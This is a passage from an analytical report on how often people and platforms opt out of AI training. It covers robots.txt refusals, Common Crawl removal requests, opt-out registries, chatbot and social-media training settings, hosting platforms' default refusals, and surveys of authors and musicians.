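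Publishers can also refuse through robots.txt, as Common Crawl encourages, instead of sending a legal request. Tobitt names Common Crawl's crawler among those that news websites block most, so the list probably leaves out many sites that refuse. A robots.txt rule is free and a legal request usually requires a lawyer, but a request can also cover pages the crawler has already collected.

Publishers and Common Crawl disagree about whether legal requests get those pages removed. News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) complains that Common Crawl had yet to remove such content, and asks it to add publishers' contact details to the list so that users can buy a licence. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, another American trade body, sent a cease-and-desist letter questioning whether Common Crawl had misled publishers about removals. Tobitt also notes that *The Atlantic*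 found articles from the *New York Times* and Danish publishers still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied lying to publishers and said nobody had claimed the removals were instant or complete.

Digital Content Next argues in its letter that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime". A publisher that agrees may see no reason to ask to be listed, so its absence from the list would be weak evidence that it accepts the crawling.

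### Works, accounts and requests

The three registries count different things, and the choice of unit can change a figure by a factor of hundreds or more. For StarCoder2, BigCode could correctly report 91, 1,561 or 22,066 refusals, depending on whether it counted accounts, repositories or files. Spawning's figure of 80 million is about 880,000 times BigCode's 91, but Spawning counted images and BigCode counted accounts. Dividing each figure by the size of its dataset makes them easier to compare.

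| Registry | What it counts | Refused | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning, all sources | Images | 80 million | 2.3 billion | 3.5% |
| Spawning, search tool only | Images | 40,000 | 2.3 billion | 0.002% |
| The Stack, StarCoder2 | Files | 22,066 | 654 million | 0.003% |
| Common Crawl, one entry | Websites | More than 900 | Not published | Unknown |

Apart from the bulk opt-outs, artists and developers opted similarly tiny shares of the material out of training. The comparison is rough because the 91 accounts include some organisations, and an image dataset taken from the whole web contains many pictures that no artist made, such as product photographs.

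Counting works gives the most weight to whoever owns the most. Even if the 40,000 images from Spawning's tool had belonged to 40,000 different artists, a single agency opting out a million photographs would have counted 25 times as much as all of them combined. Counting works is a reasonable way to measure how much material a developer has to leave out, but a misleading way to measure how many people object, particularly if the agency never asked its photographers. Counting accounts has the opposite problem, because a hobbyist with one abandoned project counts as much as a company with thousands of repositories.

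Measuring uptake would require knowing how many people could have opted out, and none of these shares is based on that number. It is hard to work out for LAION-5B, because the dataset's links don't identify who made each picture. The Stack v3 is more promising, since each entry lists the repository's owner. Hugging Face could count the distinct owners and publish how many of them had asked to opt out.

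## How many users change the training setting on platforms and chatbots?

Companies rarely publish this number, although only they could easily work it out, since they have a list of their accounts and a record of every setting. For Spawning's registry, by contrast, nobody knows how many artists could have used it. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, cites one rate that became public, the roughly 10% of members of AudioSparx, a music library, who opted out of a deal to train AI on their recordings. There is no published rate for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, X, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or GitHub Copilot.

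### AudioSparx and Udemy

AudioSparx made the deal with Stability AI, which used the library to build its music generator, Stable Audio, in 2023. The Decoder reports that the library had more than 800,000 files, and Stable Audio confirms that all of AudioSparx's artists could opt out. Newton-Rex, who once led Stability AI's audio team, was well placed to know the rate, but the essay takes it from a press report and uses it to argue against opt-outs.

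The 10% of AudioSparx members who refused falls between the 1.3% that Lawenda measured across ordinary websites and the 17% of artists who used Squarespace's switch. AudioSparx's members had to decide about one deal with one company, which takes less knowledge than editing robots.txt. They may also have minded a licensed use less than scraping, since they already sell their music through the library. Separating these effects would require knowing how many members read about the offer. If only half did, 20% of those who knew about it refused. The 10% is also a share of members, so the share of recordings withheld could be different.

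Udemy, which sells online courses made by independent teachers, gave the teachers a limited period in which to opt out of AI training. Newton-Rex cites a report by the news site 404 Media that many of them heard about it only after it had closed. Udemy has not published how many opted out in time, and any rate based on that period would count teachers who objected a week late as not having refused. Newton-Rex concludes that most people don't opt out because they don't realise they can, and that some who do know put it off. "Many" is too vague to show how common either reason was among Udemy's teachers, but for those who heard too late, not opting out doesn't show whether they consented.

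### What Facebook and Instagram users knew

On 27 May 2025 Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. It relied on what EU law calls a legitimate interest instead of asking for consent, and offered a form for objecting. Meta has not published how many people used the form. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected that many users would not agree if asked first and that most would not object if they weren't asked, but gave no numbers.

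The closest evidence is a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which the Gallup Institute carried out for the privacy group noyb. *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (noyb, 2025) reports that 27% had not heard of Meta's plans, so at most 73% could have decided whether to object. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. The share who remembered being told by Meta rose with age, from 21% of people aged 16 to 30 to 48% of those over 60. Some people will have seen a notice and forgotten it, so these figures probably understate how many saw one.

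The 7% wanted Meta to use their data. The other 93% may include people with no opinion, so not all of them were necessarily opposed. noyb had an interest in the result because it was considering a class action against Meta. It estimated that 68.5 million of Meta's 274 million EU users had never heard of the change. The 27% of its survey respondents who had never heard of it would imply 74 million, and both numbers assume that people in other countries were as aware of the change as Germans were. noyb's published survey results cover what people knew and wanted, not how many had objected.

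### LinkedIn, X and Reddit

There is even less evidence from other social networks. *LinkedIn, Facebook, and Instagram are hoovering up your data* (Brice, 2024) reports that by September 2024 LinkedIn had begun training on users' posts by default without telling them, so users leaving the setting alone before the news broke is not evidence of what they wanted.

X, formerly Twitter, has not published how many users have unticked the box that lets it train its chatbot, Grok, on their public posts. PYMNTS reports that an Irish judge, Leonie Reynolds, criticised the box's timing in court in 2024. X had started using Europeans' data on 7 May but did not offer the box until 16 July, and then not to everyone at once. The Data Protection Commission, the Irish regulator that brought the case, quotes a remark that X was training Grok on data from the weeks in between. So even users who unticked the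 box on the first day had already supplied ten weeks of posts.

Reddit sells Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts and gives individual users no way to opt out, according to theslowai's newsletter *Your Data Are Training AI, and Silence Counted as Yes*. Reddit therefore has no opt-out rate to measure.

### How a developer opts out of Copilot training

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has one of the simpler opt-outs. GitHub announced on 25 March 2026 that it would train AI models on individual users' prompts, Copilot's suggestions and the surrounding code unless users opted out. The change took effect on 24 April, which gave users 30 days to decide.

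GitHub users can opt out of AI training by turning off one option on the Copilot features page of their account settings. heise's *GitHub will train Copilot models with user data in the future* describes this route, while GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* directs users to a "Privacy" heading. Users don't have to fill in a form or give a reason. Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, must also respect the choice if GitHub shares the data with it.

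GitHub's training setting covers the whole account, so a freelance developer can't protect a client's private repository while allowing training on a hobby project. Users complained about this when GitHub announced the change. GitHub doesn't train on private code merely stored on its servers, but it may use the parts that Copilot handles while someone is working on them. The change applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, but not to Business and Enterprise customers or to students and teachers who get Pro free.

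Opting out late has a limited effect, because GitHub promises only to stop collecting data from that point on. A developer who found the setting on 24 June would already have supplied two months of data. Opting out of Copilot training also doesn't remove published code from The Stack, which requires a separate request to BigCode.

GitHub kept training turned off for anyone who had previously refused to let it collect the same data for "product improvements". This protects people who had already objected, but it would make a published opt-out rate harder to interpret, because the rate would include people who made their choice before GitHub announced the training and who may not have heard of it.

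### How an Instagram user objects to Meta

Meta's procedure is longer, and its scope is harder to work out. In October 2026 the company changed its commercial terms for business accounts so that it could use content from websites connected to those accounts to develop and train its products. Cole (2026), in *Here's How to Object to Meta's AI Training*, describes the change as buried in the terms and credits the journalism site Nieman Lab with first reporting it. After protests, Meta delayed the start from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train", and limited the uses to its advertising and business products. The new wording still gives Meta wide freedom to use the material.

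British and EU users can object to the use of their information for Meta AI by filling in a form. Users who posted instructions for the Instagram app reached it by opening the menu, going to the privacy centre and tapping "object". The form asked for their reasons, and Meta emailed them to say it had approved the objection. Users didn't have to give reasons in 2025, according to Verbraucherzentrale's *"Meta AI" bei Facebook, Instagram und WhatsApp* (2025), a notice from an Italian consumer advice centre.

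Cole tried the website, using software that made the computer appear to be in London. The steps were to open the privacy centre, select "Submit a privacy rights request", choose Instagram and answer a question about how to object, which led to separate options for Meta AI and for information from third parties. Choosing Meta AI produced an error message that the form was available only in certain regions. The same happened with an apparent location in Belgium, and with one in the United States the options didn't appear at all. Cole's account was American, so Europeans may never see the error, but it shows how someone could try to object and leave no objection for Meta to count.

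Facebook and Instagram have separate forms, so a photographer who uses both has to object twice. It's unclear whether objecting would protect the photographer's own website if the site is connected to a business account. The forms concern personal information, and EU data protection law does not cover information about companies unless it identifies a person.

Whether Meta can train on a user's older posts depends on when the user objected. vzhh, Hamburg's consumer advice centre, warns that only people who objected by 26 May 2025 could keep their data out completely. *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a guide from the German university RPTU, explains that a later objection covers only content published from then on, so earlier posts and pictures remain available for training. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian consumer council, complained to Meta that the deadline restricted a right that people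 can exercise at any time. Theslowai says that people who have objected may need to do so again before a later training run.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Many chatbots also train on users' data by default. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, last updated from companies' own pages on 2 December 2026, lists 15 of 27 AI tools as doing so, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared six developers' privacy policies and found that all six developers trained on chats, and that Google and Meta gave no clear way to opt out. By September 2026, *How To Stop AI Companies From Training On Your Data* (James, 2026) gave opt-out steps for both companies' chatbots.

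ChatGPT users can opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls in the settings. OpenAI knows which users have done this and excluded them when it sampled messages sent up to December 2025 to study how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, breaks usage down by subscription plan, region, age and type of first name, but doesn't give the share of users who opted out. That share would also help readers judge the usage figures, because people who opt out may use ChatGPT for different things, such as confidential work.

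OpenAI has the opposite default for business customers and doesn't train on their data unless they opt in. It would be interesting to compare the share of businesses that opt in with the share of individuals who opt out, though a company with a legal department isn't a typical user.

Anthropic could publish the most informative rate, but it has not released how many Claude users allowed training on their chats and how many refused. Until September 2025 it trained on chats only if users had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change to a policy that allows training unless the user turns it off. Existing users were shown the choice in a pop-up window and had to make a selection by 8 October to continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). New users chose when they signed up. Every active user was therefore shown the setting,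 so the rate would be much less affected by users not knowing about it, which makes other rates hard to interpret. Some people may still have accepted the new terms without reading them, which would make their chats available for training.

*Position* (2025), a paper on chatbot privacy, notes that Anthropic also extended the time it keeps data from 30 days to five years for users who don't opt out. It adds that if users who do opt out rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic may still use that conversation for training. A count of opted-out accounts would therefore overstate the number whose chats never reach training.

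In late 2026, Google added another control, which lets users choose whether Google trains its generative models on the media saved in their search history (Schwartz, *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, 1 December 2026). The control is too new to have a meaningful uptake rate.

### What users choose when they know about a setting

Surveys of chatbot users have looked at attitudes more than behaviour. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), participants objected to companies sharing chat data, particularly without informed consent or anonymisation. They were also unwilling to give chatbots access to their emails, search history or devices in return for better services, including a subscription worth $200 a month. These answers suggest that many people would refuse training if asked, but the study didn't observe whether participants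 changed a training setting.

Some people know about a setting but never change it. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed 116 students and employees who used both ChatGPT and their university's chatbot, which let them choose between AI models. Of these, 78.4% knew they could switch models, but only 41.4% had ever done so, or about 53% of those who knew. Switching models can improve the answers straight away, whereas turning off training makes no visible difference, so even fewer people might change a training setting. People who are worried about their privacy might be more motivated, though, and many of the university users may have been happy with the default model.

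### What a company would have to publish

A rate of, say, 3% means little on its own. To interpret it, outsiders would need four numbers: how many accounts could opt out, how many of their owners saw a notice, how many opened the setting, and how many turned training off. If everyone who opened the setting had seen the notice, uptake is the product of three shares:

```
uptake = (saw notice / eligible) × (opened / saw notice) × (turned off / opened)
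```

Two invented companies can have the same uptake for very different reasons.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Saw a notice | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Opened the setting | 600,000 | 32,000 |
| Turned training off | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Uptake | 3% | 3% |
| Refusals among those who opened the setting | 5% | 94% |

Most of company A's users looked at the setting and left training on, which is fair evidence that they don't mind it much. At company B, few people knew about the setting, and 94% of those who looked at it refused. That rate may not hold for company B's other users, since people who object to training are more likely to look for the setting. The company could find out by showing the setting to a random sample of users, with neither answer preselected, and could then publish the results.

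Companies would need to count the people who saw a notice, not the notices sent, because the German survey of Meta's users shows that the two numbers differ. Meta would also need to report separately how many objections people started, how many they submitted and how many it approved. Otherwise, a broken form would look like a lack of interest. GitHub would need to list choices carried over from the older setting separately from those made after 25 March 2026.

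## Who sets the opt-outs that exist, the site owner or the platform?

A robots.txt rule against GPTBot looks the same whether the site owner typed it or the site's software added it, and most surveys count both as refusals. Lawenda traced who had set the opt-outs in the five-country survey. Default settings chosen by a platform or hosting company accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

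### Tracing a refusal to its author

Platforms and hosts generate many robots.txt files from templates, so their customers' files share details such as shopping cart paths or a comment left by the software. Lawenda compared the files with five vendors' templates, then looked for identical copies among the refusals that matched no template.

| Origin | How Lawenda recognised it | What the owner may have done |
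|---|---|---|
| Vendor default | Template that refuses unless the customer changes a setting | Nothing |
| Vendor option | Template that refuses only if the customer switches the refusal on | Turned on a switch |
| Shared file | No known template, but identical to another site's refusal, byte for byte | Copied a list or installed a plugin |
| Individual file | No template and no identical copy | Written the rule |

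Lawenda used the vendors' help pages, archived copies and the files themselves to establish which settings were on from the start. The sorting into shared and individual files is sometimes wrong. It counts files as "shared" when two owners independently write the same short rule against GPTBot, and it counts a template with one local change as individual.

Individual files are the largest group in Poland (42% of opt-outs), Hungary (51%) and Germany (58%), but software appeared to have generated 43% of the individual files. More of the files turned out to be copies when Lawenda ignored differences in capital letters, blank lines, sitemap links and the site's own name. The files that remained unique covered only 0.23% to 0.44% of the reachable sites on each list, so fewer than one reachable site in 200 has a refusal that its owner probably wrote.

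### Shoptet's Czech and Slovak shops

Shoptet, the platform behind most of the Czech and Slovak refusals, hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. Merchants can separately allow or refuse search, AI answers and AI training, or leave any of them unset. By default, Shoptet allows search, refuses training and leaves AI answers unset, so the Content Signals line in robots.txt mentions only search and training. Cloudflare, which designed the format, treats a missing value as no preference.

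Shoptet seems to have added the line in a single release. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files and found that 23 shops gained the line between captures in August and September 2026. A trial shop that opened on 5 November had the same values preselected. By October the line was on 60.3% of the Czech shops with Shoptet's template, 62.4% of the Slovak ones and 67.0% of the Hungarian ones.

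Without this one template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. A survey in July would probably have found rates close to the lower figures. The Czech rate therefore more than quadrupled within weeks, which could have happened with hardly any merchants making a decision.

About 1% of the shops have a line that permits every use. Shoptet's preselected values never produce that line, so someone must have chosen it. Roughly a third or more of the shops have no line at all. Shoptet may not have applied the new values to every existing shop. Some merchants may also have cleared the setting, but probably not that many within two months.

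The platform also explains most of the gap between Czech or Slovak sites and German ones. Czech sites are 3.24 percentage points more likely to opt out than German sites, but only 0.33 points more likely once Lawenda adjusts for platform. The Slovak gap shrinks from 2.36 points to 0.38. Czech owners are probably not much keener to refuse than German owners, and more of them rent their shops from Shoptet. The adjustment somewhat overstates Shoptet's influence, because a shop that has replaced its robots.txt no longer looks like a Shoptet shop. The platform explains less of the gap between Poland and Germany, which falls only from 1.50 points to 1.24.

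Shoptet also matters less in Slovakia as a whole than the Common Crawl list suggests. Its line refuses training but doesn't turn away Common Crawl's crawler, so its shops stay on a list that omits most sites blocking that crawler. Lawenda's random sample of registered Slovak domains has a different mix:

| Origin of Slovak opt-outs | Common Crawl list | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor default | 71% | 30% (101 sites) |
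| Vendor option or shared file | 7% | 23% (78 sites) |
| Individual file | 22% | 47% (156 sites) |

In the random sample, individual files outnumber vendors' default refusals. Shoptet probably also accounts for less than 78% of opt-outs across all Czech sites.

### Shops and hosts that block AI crawlers by default

IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, goes further than Shoptet and blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt by default. Merchants who want to allow them have to change a setting to "yes". Of the 2,558 Polish IdoSell shops that Lawenda identified, 95.2% still had the block, so at most about one merchant in twenty had changed the setting.

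PixelX, a German hosting company, adds a robots.txt file containing an opt-out to every site it hosts that doesn't have its own. Lawenda found 2,478 sites with this file but had no other way to recognise PixelX's customers, so outsiders can't tell how many other customers replaced it with their own.

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets for its users. The term covers refusals as well as permissions, since in both cases the platform's setting takes the place of the user's decision. It comes from research on cookie banners, where the preselected answer often favours the company collecting the data. Shoptet and IdoSell, by contrast, preselect the answer that favours the site owner.

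Delegating opt-outs to a vendor is practical because the vendor can keep one list of crawlers up to date for everyone. Owners who write their own rules tend to miss crawlers they haven't heard of. In *Declare your AIndependence*, Cloudflare's 2024 announcement of its blocking button, Bocharov, Vargas and colleagues found that popular sites' robots.txt files often named GPTBot but not ByteDance's crawler, which sent more requests than any other AI crawler.

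But a platform that opts out its shops by default also decides for merchants who would rather be included, such as a shop that wants chatbots to know its products. Lawenda points out that the defaults of a few platforms may affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available to train models, and whether AI assistants can access thousands of small shops.

### When the owner has to turn the refusal on

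Far fewer sites refuse training when their owners have to find a switch first.

| Platform and customers | Setting if the owner does nothing | Sites with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell shops in Poland | Refuse | 95.2% |
| Shoptet shops in three countries | Refuse training | 60.3–67.0% |
| Squarespace sites of US artists | No refusal | 17% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt in five countries | No refusal | 0.32–2.09% |
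| Squarespace sites in five countries | No refusal | 0.19% |

Lawenda concludes that the opt-out rates for defaults and options differ by more than a factor of ten. The difference is probably smaller, because the lists behind the two lowest rates leave out most of the sites that used these switches. Cloudflare's managed file and Squarespace's switch both disallow Common Crawl's crawler. In the Slovak random sample, 46 of the 47 sites with Cloudflare's managed file were missing from the Common Crawl list.

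The Slovak sample allows a rough correction. Only about 4% of the sites that refuse Common Crawl's crawler by name were on the list, compared with 26% of all other sites. If this sixfold difference held in all five countries, Squarespace's rate would be about 1% instead of 0.19%, and Cloudflare's would be between 2% and 13%. The correction is too strong for Poland, where Lawenda added domains from older crawls and links. Even 13% is far below the 60% that Shoptet reached without asking site owners.

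This bias also explains part of the gap between the refusal rates of 0.19% among European Squarespace sites and 17% among the American artists Liu and colleagues studied. The artists' addresses came from membership directories, so blocking a crawler didn't remove anyone from the count. After correcting for the bias, the artists still refused about 14 times as often.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the customers. Concept artists and animators sell the kind of work that image generators imitate, and members of a professional organisation can hear about a switch from colleagues. Squarespace's European customers presumably include many cafés, consultants and small firms with less to lose from AI training. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because Lawenda's crawl came a year after the artist study appeared, which gave Squarespace customers longer to learn about the switch.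 Lawenda's broader count, which includes unpublished Squarespace sites, gives 1.8%, still about a tenth of the artists' rate.

Uptake of an option can therefore vary greatly with customers' occupations. By contrast, similar shares of Shoptet shops had the platform's preselected refusal in every country where Lawenda found them.

### Cloudflare's button, question and managed file

Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). Since 2024 it has offered a button, a question, a managed file and several different defaults for handling AI crawlers, so an opt-out on a Cloudflare site can be a deliberate choice or a setting that nobody touched.

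In July 2024 Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on the free plan, a one-click switch that blocks AI crawlers at the network. Bocharov and colleagues report that in the month before, AI crawlers visited about 39% of the million most popular sites on Cloudflare, but only 2.98% of the million blocked or challenged them. Of the ten most popular sites, 40% did so, as did 8.9% of the top 10,000.

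Engadget's *Cloudflare is taking a stand against AI website scrapers* reported a much higher figure at the same time, saying that 85.2% of Cloudflare's customers had chosen to block even the AI crawlers that identify themselves honestly. If only 2.98% of the top million sites were blocking any AI crawlers, the 85.2% can't be a share of all customers. The two figures are consistent if the 85.2% counts only customers who had made a decision about these crawlers. In that case, and if the two groups of sites were alike, about 3.5% of customers had made a decision (2.98 divided by 0.852). The blocking rate among those who decide is high partly because people who object are the most likely to look for the setting.

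Later in 2024 Cloudflare reported that more than 133,000 websites were using the original version of the button and that over 90,000 had adopted an updated one, with about 240 more joining every hour. It gave no total to compare these numbers with, so the best estimate of the adoption rate that year is the 5.7% that Liu and colleagues measured among popular Cloudflare sites. Sites that had turned the button on were twice as likely as the others to have rules against AI crawlers in robots.txt (24% against 12%), which suggests that their owners did want to refuse.

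Accounts differ on how Cloudflare has treated new domains since July 2025. Lawenda describes a question asking owners whether to block AI crawlers, while Cloudflare's press release describes a "new default setting". If no answer is filled in, owners' choices would be good evidence of what they want. If "block" is already selected, many owners will click through, and the result is closer to Shoptet's.

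Search Engine Land reported in December 2025 that Cloudflare had blocked 416 billion AI crawler requests since July. That figure doesn't measure how many site owners had refused, because a single site can receive thousands of requests a day.

Cloudflare's managed robots.txt is separate from the block. Customers have to turn it on, using a setting that Cloudflare's documentation calls "Set your preference to block training in robots.txt". Vendor options account for 13% of Polish opt-outs, and most of those come from the managed file. It is far more common among sites that rank well in American searches. Of the 14,638 sites in Meng Liu's data that block Google-Extended, about 9,200 have the managed file, but nearly all the large sites wrote the rule themselves.

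Turning on the managed file is a decision to refuse AI training, so it is much better evidence of the owner's wishes than Shoptet's line. But it is poor evidence that the owner wanted to refuse Google in particular, because Cloudflare supplied the list of crawlers and many of the 9,200 owners may never have heard of Google-Extended.

### Refusals that change after the owner has made them

A vendor can also change what a customer's earlier choice means. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing another signal, which states how much of a page may be reused after crawling. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, explain that every customer who had already turned on the managed file would get the value "reference", which permits indexing, short excerpts and links back. A customer who turned on the file in 2025 to refuse training could therefore be stating a preference about excerpts a year later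 that they never chose.

In the same announcement, Cloudflare said that from 15 September 2026 it planned to apply customers' training blocks to the single crawler that Google, Apple and Microsoft each use for both search and training. The change would include customers who had pressed the original button, unless they asked for an exception. A photographer who had blocked AI crawlers with that button in 2024 could therefore have disappeared from Google's search results in 2026.

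Cloudflare softened the plan in August. Lee's *Say it once* describes a new "Disallow" setting that writes a refusal of training into robots.txt but still admits combined crawlers for search. To be admitted, their operators must obey the refusal, let sites opt out of AI summaries, report which pages they made available for training, and show publicly that refusing doesn't harm search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on 15 September, presents a model, shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that lets sites stay in search while refusing training.

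The August post also split the default for new customers. Those who tick a box saying they earn money from advertising on their pages start with training refused, and everyone else starts with no restrictions. The box is about advertising, so a blogger who ticks it but doesn't mind AI training would still publish a refusal unless they changed the default.

New customers also get a feature called Bot Preference Sync, which rewrites robots.txt to match their settings in Cloudflare's control panel and updates the list of crawlers from time to time. This fixes the frequent mismatch between an owner's file and network rules. Lee reports that some crawlers treated the mismatch as a reason to ignore the file. But because the feature updates the list, a crawler's name in the file no longer shows that the owner has heard of that crawler.

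Cloudflare said it would ask customers with the older managed file, which covered millions of domains in 2025, to review and confirm their preferences before moving to the new system. If Cloudflare published how many owners confirmed the opt-out, how many dropped it and how many never replied, the results would be one of the largest tests so far of whether people still want an opt-out that is already in place.

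### What an unchanged setting reveals

Other platforms allow AI training unless the site owner objects, and Springnest seems to be one of them. Its help page for customers whose websites take guest bookings, *Choosing how AI tools may use your content*, discusses what they lose by "unticking" search, AI answers or AI training, which suggests that the boxes start out ticked. The page adds that customers lose the least by refusing training, which has no effect on whether a site appears in AI answers today.

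The permissions on such sites should not be read as consent, nor Shoptet's refusals as objections. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 shops and 400 of the owners are objectors, meaning they would refuse AI training if they knew about it and refusing had no downside. The other 600 don't mind. In both groups, one owner in twenty opens the settings and chooses what they want. The table shows what a survey would find under each default.

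| Default | Shops refusing | Objectors among them | Shops allowing | Objectors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 970 | 400 (41%) | 30 | 0 (0%) |
| Allow | 20 | 20 (100%) | 980 | 380 (39%) |

The owners and their opinions are the same in both rows, but the number of refusals falls from 970 to 20. Without seeing a shop's file, an observer would estimate a 40% chance that its owner objects. Finding the default still in place raises or lowers that estimate by about one percentage point. The setting depends on the owner's opinion only for the 50 owners who changed it or would have changed it under the opposite default.

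Real defaults could be somewhat more informative if merchants read about them and chose to keep them. The files can't show whether owners know about the setting, so Lawenda suggests asking owners on hosted platforms. Lawenda also compares three designs a platform could adopt. Refusing by default and telling customers protects the most sites, asking at sign-up records the owner's own answer, and setting no default leaves the decision to owners, most of whom do nothing. The law is unsettled on whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision. But anyone who discounts the 970 refusals as evidence of what owners want, because the platform set them, must discount the 980 permissions for the same reason.

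## What do creators answer when they are asked directly?

A website's files don't show what its owner thinks about AI training, but since 2024 rights organisations, publishers and the British government have asked creators directly. Nearly all the creators who answer say that AI companies should need permission. They wouldn't necessarily refuse it, and many authors have agreed when publishers asked on stated terms. Many others never reply, so a publisher that requires a yes has to leave their work out.

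### Wanting to be asked

Newton-Rex contrasts the low uptake of opt-outs with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand. In that poll, 95% said that AI companies must ask copyright holders for permission before using their works as input. *AI and Music* (Goldmedia, 2024) describes the method, an online survey of APRA AMCOS members between 31 May and 20 June 2024. APRA AMCOS commissioned the study and licenses its members' music, so it could expect to collect fees if AI companies had to pay.

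Fewer than 4% of APRA AMCOS's more than 119,000 members took part in the survey. Dean Ormston, its chief executive, considered that participation high and took it as a sign of deep concern. But members with no opinion about AI probably skipped the survey, so the 95% may be well above the figure for the whole membership.

The question was also about a principle, and a composer who thinks companies must ask permission may be happy to say yes when they do. In the same survey, 38% had used AI in their own work. Only 5% of the sample did not support the permission rule, so at least 87% of the AI users supported it. And 93% wanted copyright holders to share in the money, for example through a licence, which makes sense only if some training goes ahead.

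British writers gave similar answers to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees on their behalf. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, 91% would not necessarily object to training if they gave permission, and 96% if they received fair pay. About 81% would welcome a collective licence, which covers many authors under one agreement, and 72% wanted a right to opt out. So most of these writers seem willing to accept a scheme that covers their work by default, as long as it pays them and lets them leave.

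The ALCS survey also found that 77% of writers did not know whether an AI company had used their work. ALCS's chief executive, Barbara Hayes, writes in its *A Brave New World* that many writers therefore "don't know how to feel about it". An opt-out count cannot show what writers think if they have no settled opinion.

Newton-Rex reports roughly the same numbers from polls of authors and artists, citing the Society of Authors and DACS, which represent British writers and visual artists. All these organisations speak for creators, and their polls attract people who already follow the subject. Self-Publishing Advice said of an ALCS survey that the writers who take part will tend to be interested in licences. Open links make this bias worse. Copyright Licensing New Zealand's *Writers & Publishers AI survey results* (2025) is based on 120 complete responses to a link sent out by email and social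 media, so its response rate can't be calculated.

The general public is less united than creators. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults reported by InPublishing, 67% wanted AI companies to pay the creators whose work they had used, 9% did not, and about a quarter chose neither. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which sells licences for AI use, paid for the poll.

### Publishers that waited for a yes

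Cambridge has also asked its own authors whether it may license their books for AI training. It could arguably have done so without asking, because its contracts already covered derivative uses. Ben Denne, who directs its academic book publishing, explains in Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that the press asked anyway because nobody who signed those contracts knew this technology was coming. Cambridge does not license a book if the author doesn't reply.

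By January 2025 Cambridge had contacted about 17,000 authors, and a majority had opted in. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* later put the number consulted at more than 40,000, again with a majority in favour. Cambridge gives no exact share and doesn't separate the authors who declined from those who never replied. An early report in the Bookseller, quoted by VIU Library, said that only a small minority had declined. These accounts would fit, for example, 55% agreeing, 5% declining and 40% not replying.

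The acceptance rate for books is probably lower than the rate for authors. When a book has several authors, Cambridge needs all of them to agree, and Denne says that a sizable number of books are stuck because only some have. If 60% of authors agreed, and co-authors decided independently, only about 22% of books with three authors would be cleared. Co-authors probably talk to each other, which would raise that figure. For edited volumes, Cambridge asks only the editors and takes their yes to cover every contributor, so many people who wrote chapters were never asked.

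HarperCollins wrote to thousands of authors, offering money up front to license their nonfiction books to an AI company it did not name, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. The fee was $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher, and the terms limited how much of a book's text the AI system could reproduce. BGR's *HarperCollins Asks Authors To License Their Books To Train AI Models* describes an offer to one author of $2,500 for three years, with no room to negotiate.

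Publishers Lunch reports that Brian Murray, the chief executive of HarperCollins, said the "vast majority" of the authors "we have spoken with" had accepted. They could still be a minority of the authors HarperCollins wrote to. For example, if a publisher writes to 3,000 authors, speaks to 1,000 of them and signs 900, then 90% of the authors it spoke with have agreed, but only 30% of those it wrote to.

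Even authors who accepted may have disliked the idea. Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said most of the authors he represents were uneasy, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). An uneasy author might still take $2,500, especially if they think AI companies will use the book anyway. An author who declined may have objected to the price. The Authors Guild, which supports licensing in general, argued that an equal split gave the publisher far too much.

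MIT Press's survey is the only one of these with a published response rate. The press emailed its authors on 7 November 2024, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books*. The press had no deal to offer yet and wanted to know what authors would accept. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports that it asked about 6,000 authors and received just over 850 replies, or 14%. Most people ignore a request to do something, even from their own publisher. The response rate was slightly below the 17% of artists who turned on Squarespace's switch for refusing AI crawlers.

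Half of the authors who replied were open to licensing on certain conditions, mainly payment and reliable credit. About 10% were undecided, 3% would allow training without any conditions, and another 3% would allow it without consent or payment as long as the model credited them. The remaining third or so were presumably mostly authors who objected outright. Brand and colleagues sorted written comments into these groups, and some comments didn't fit neatly. For example, one author counted as open to licensing wrote, "I do not agree with the practice, but believe it is inevitable."

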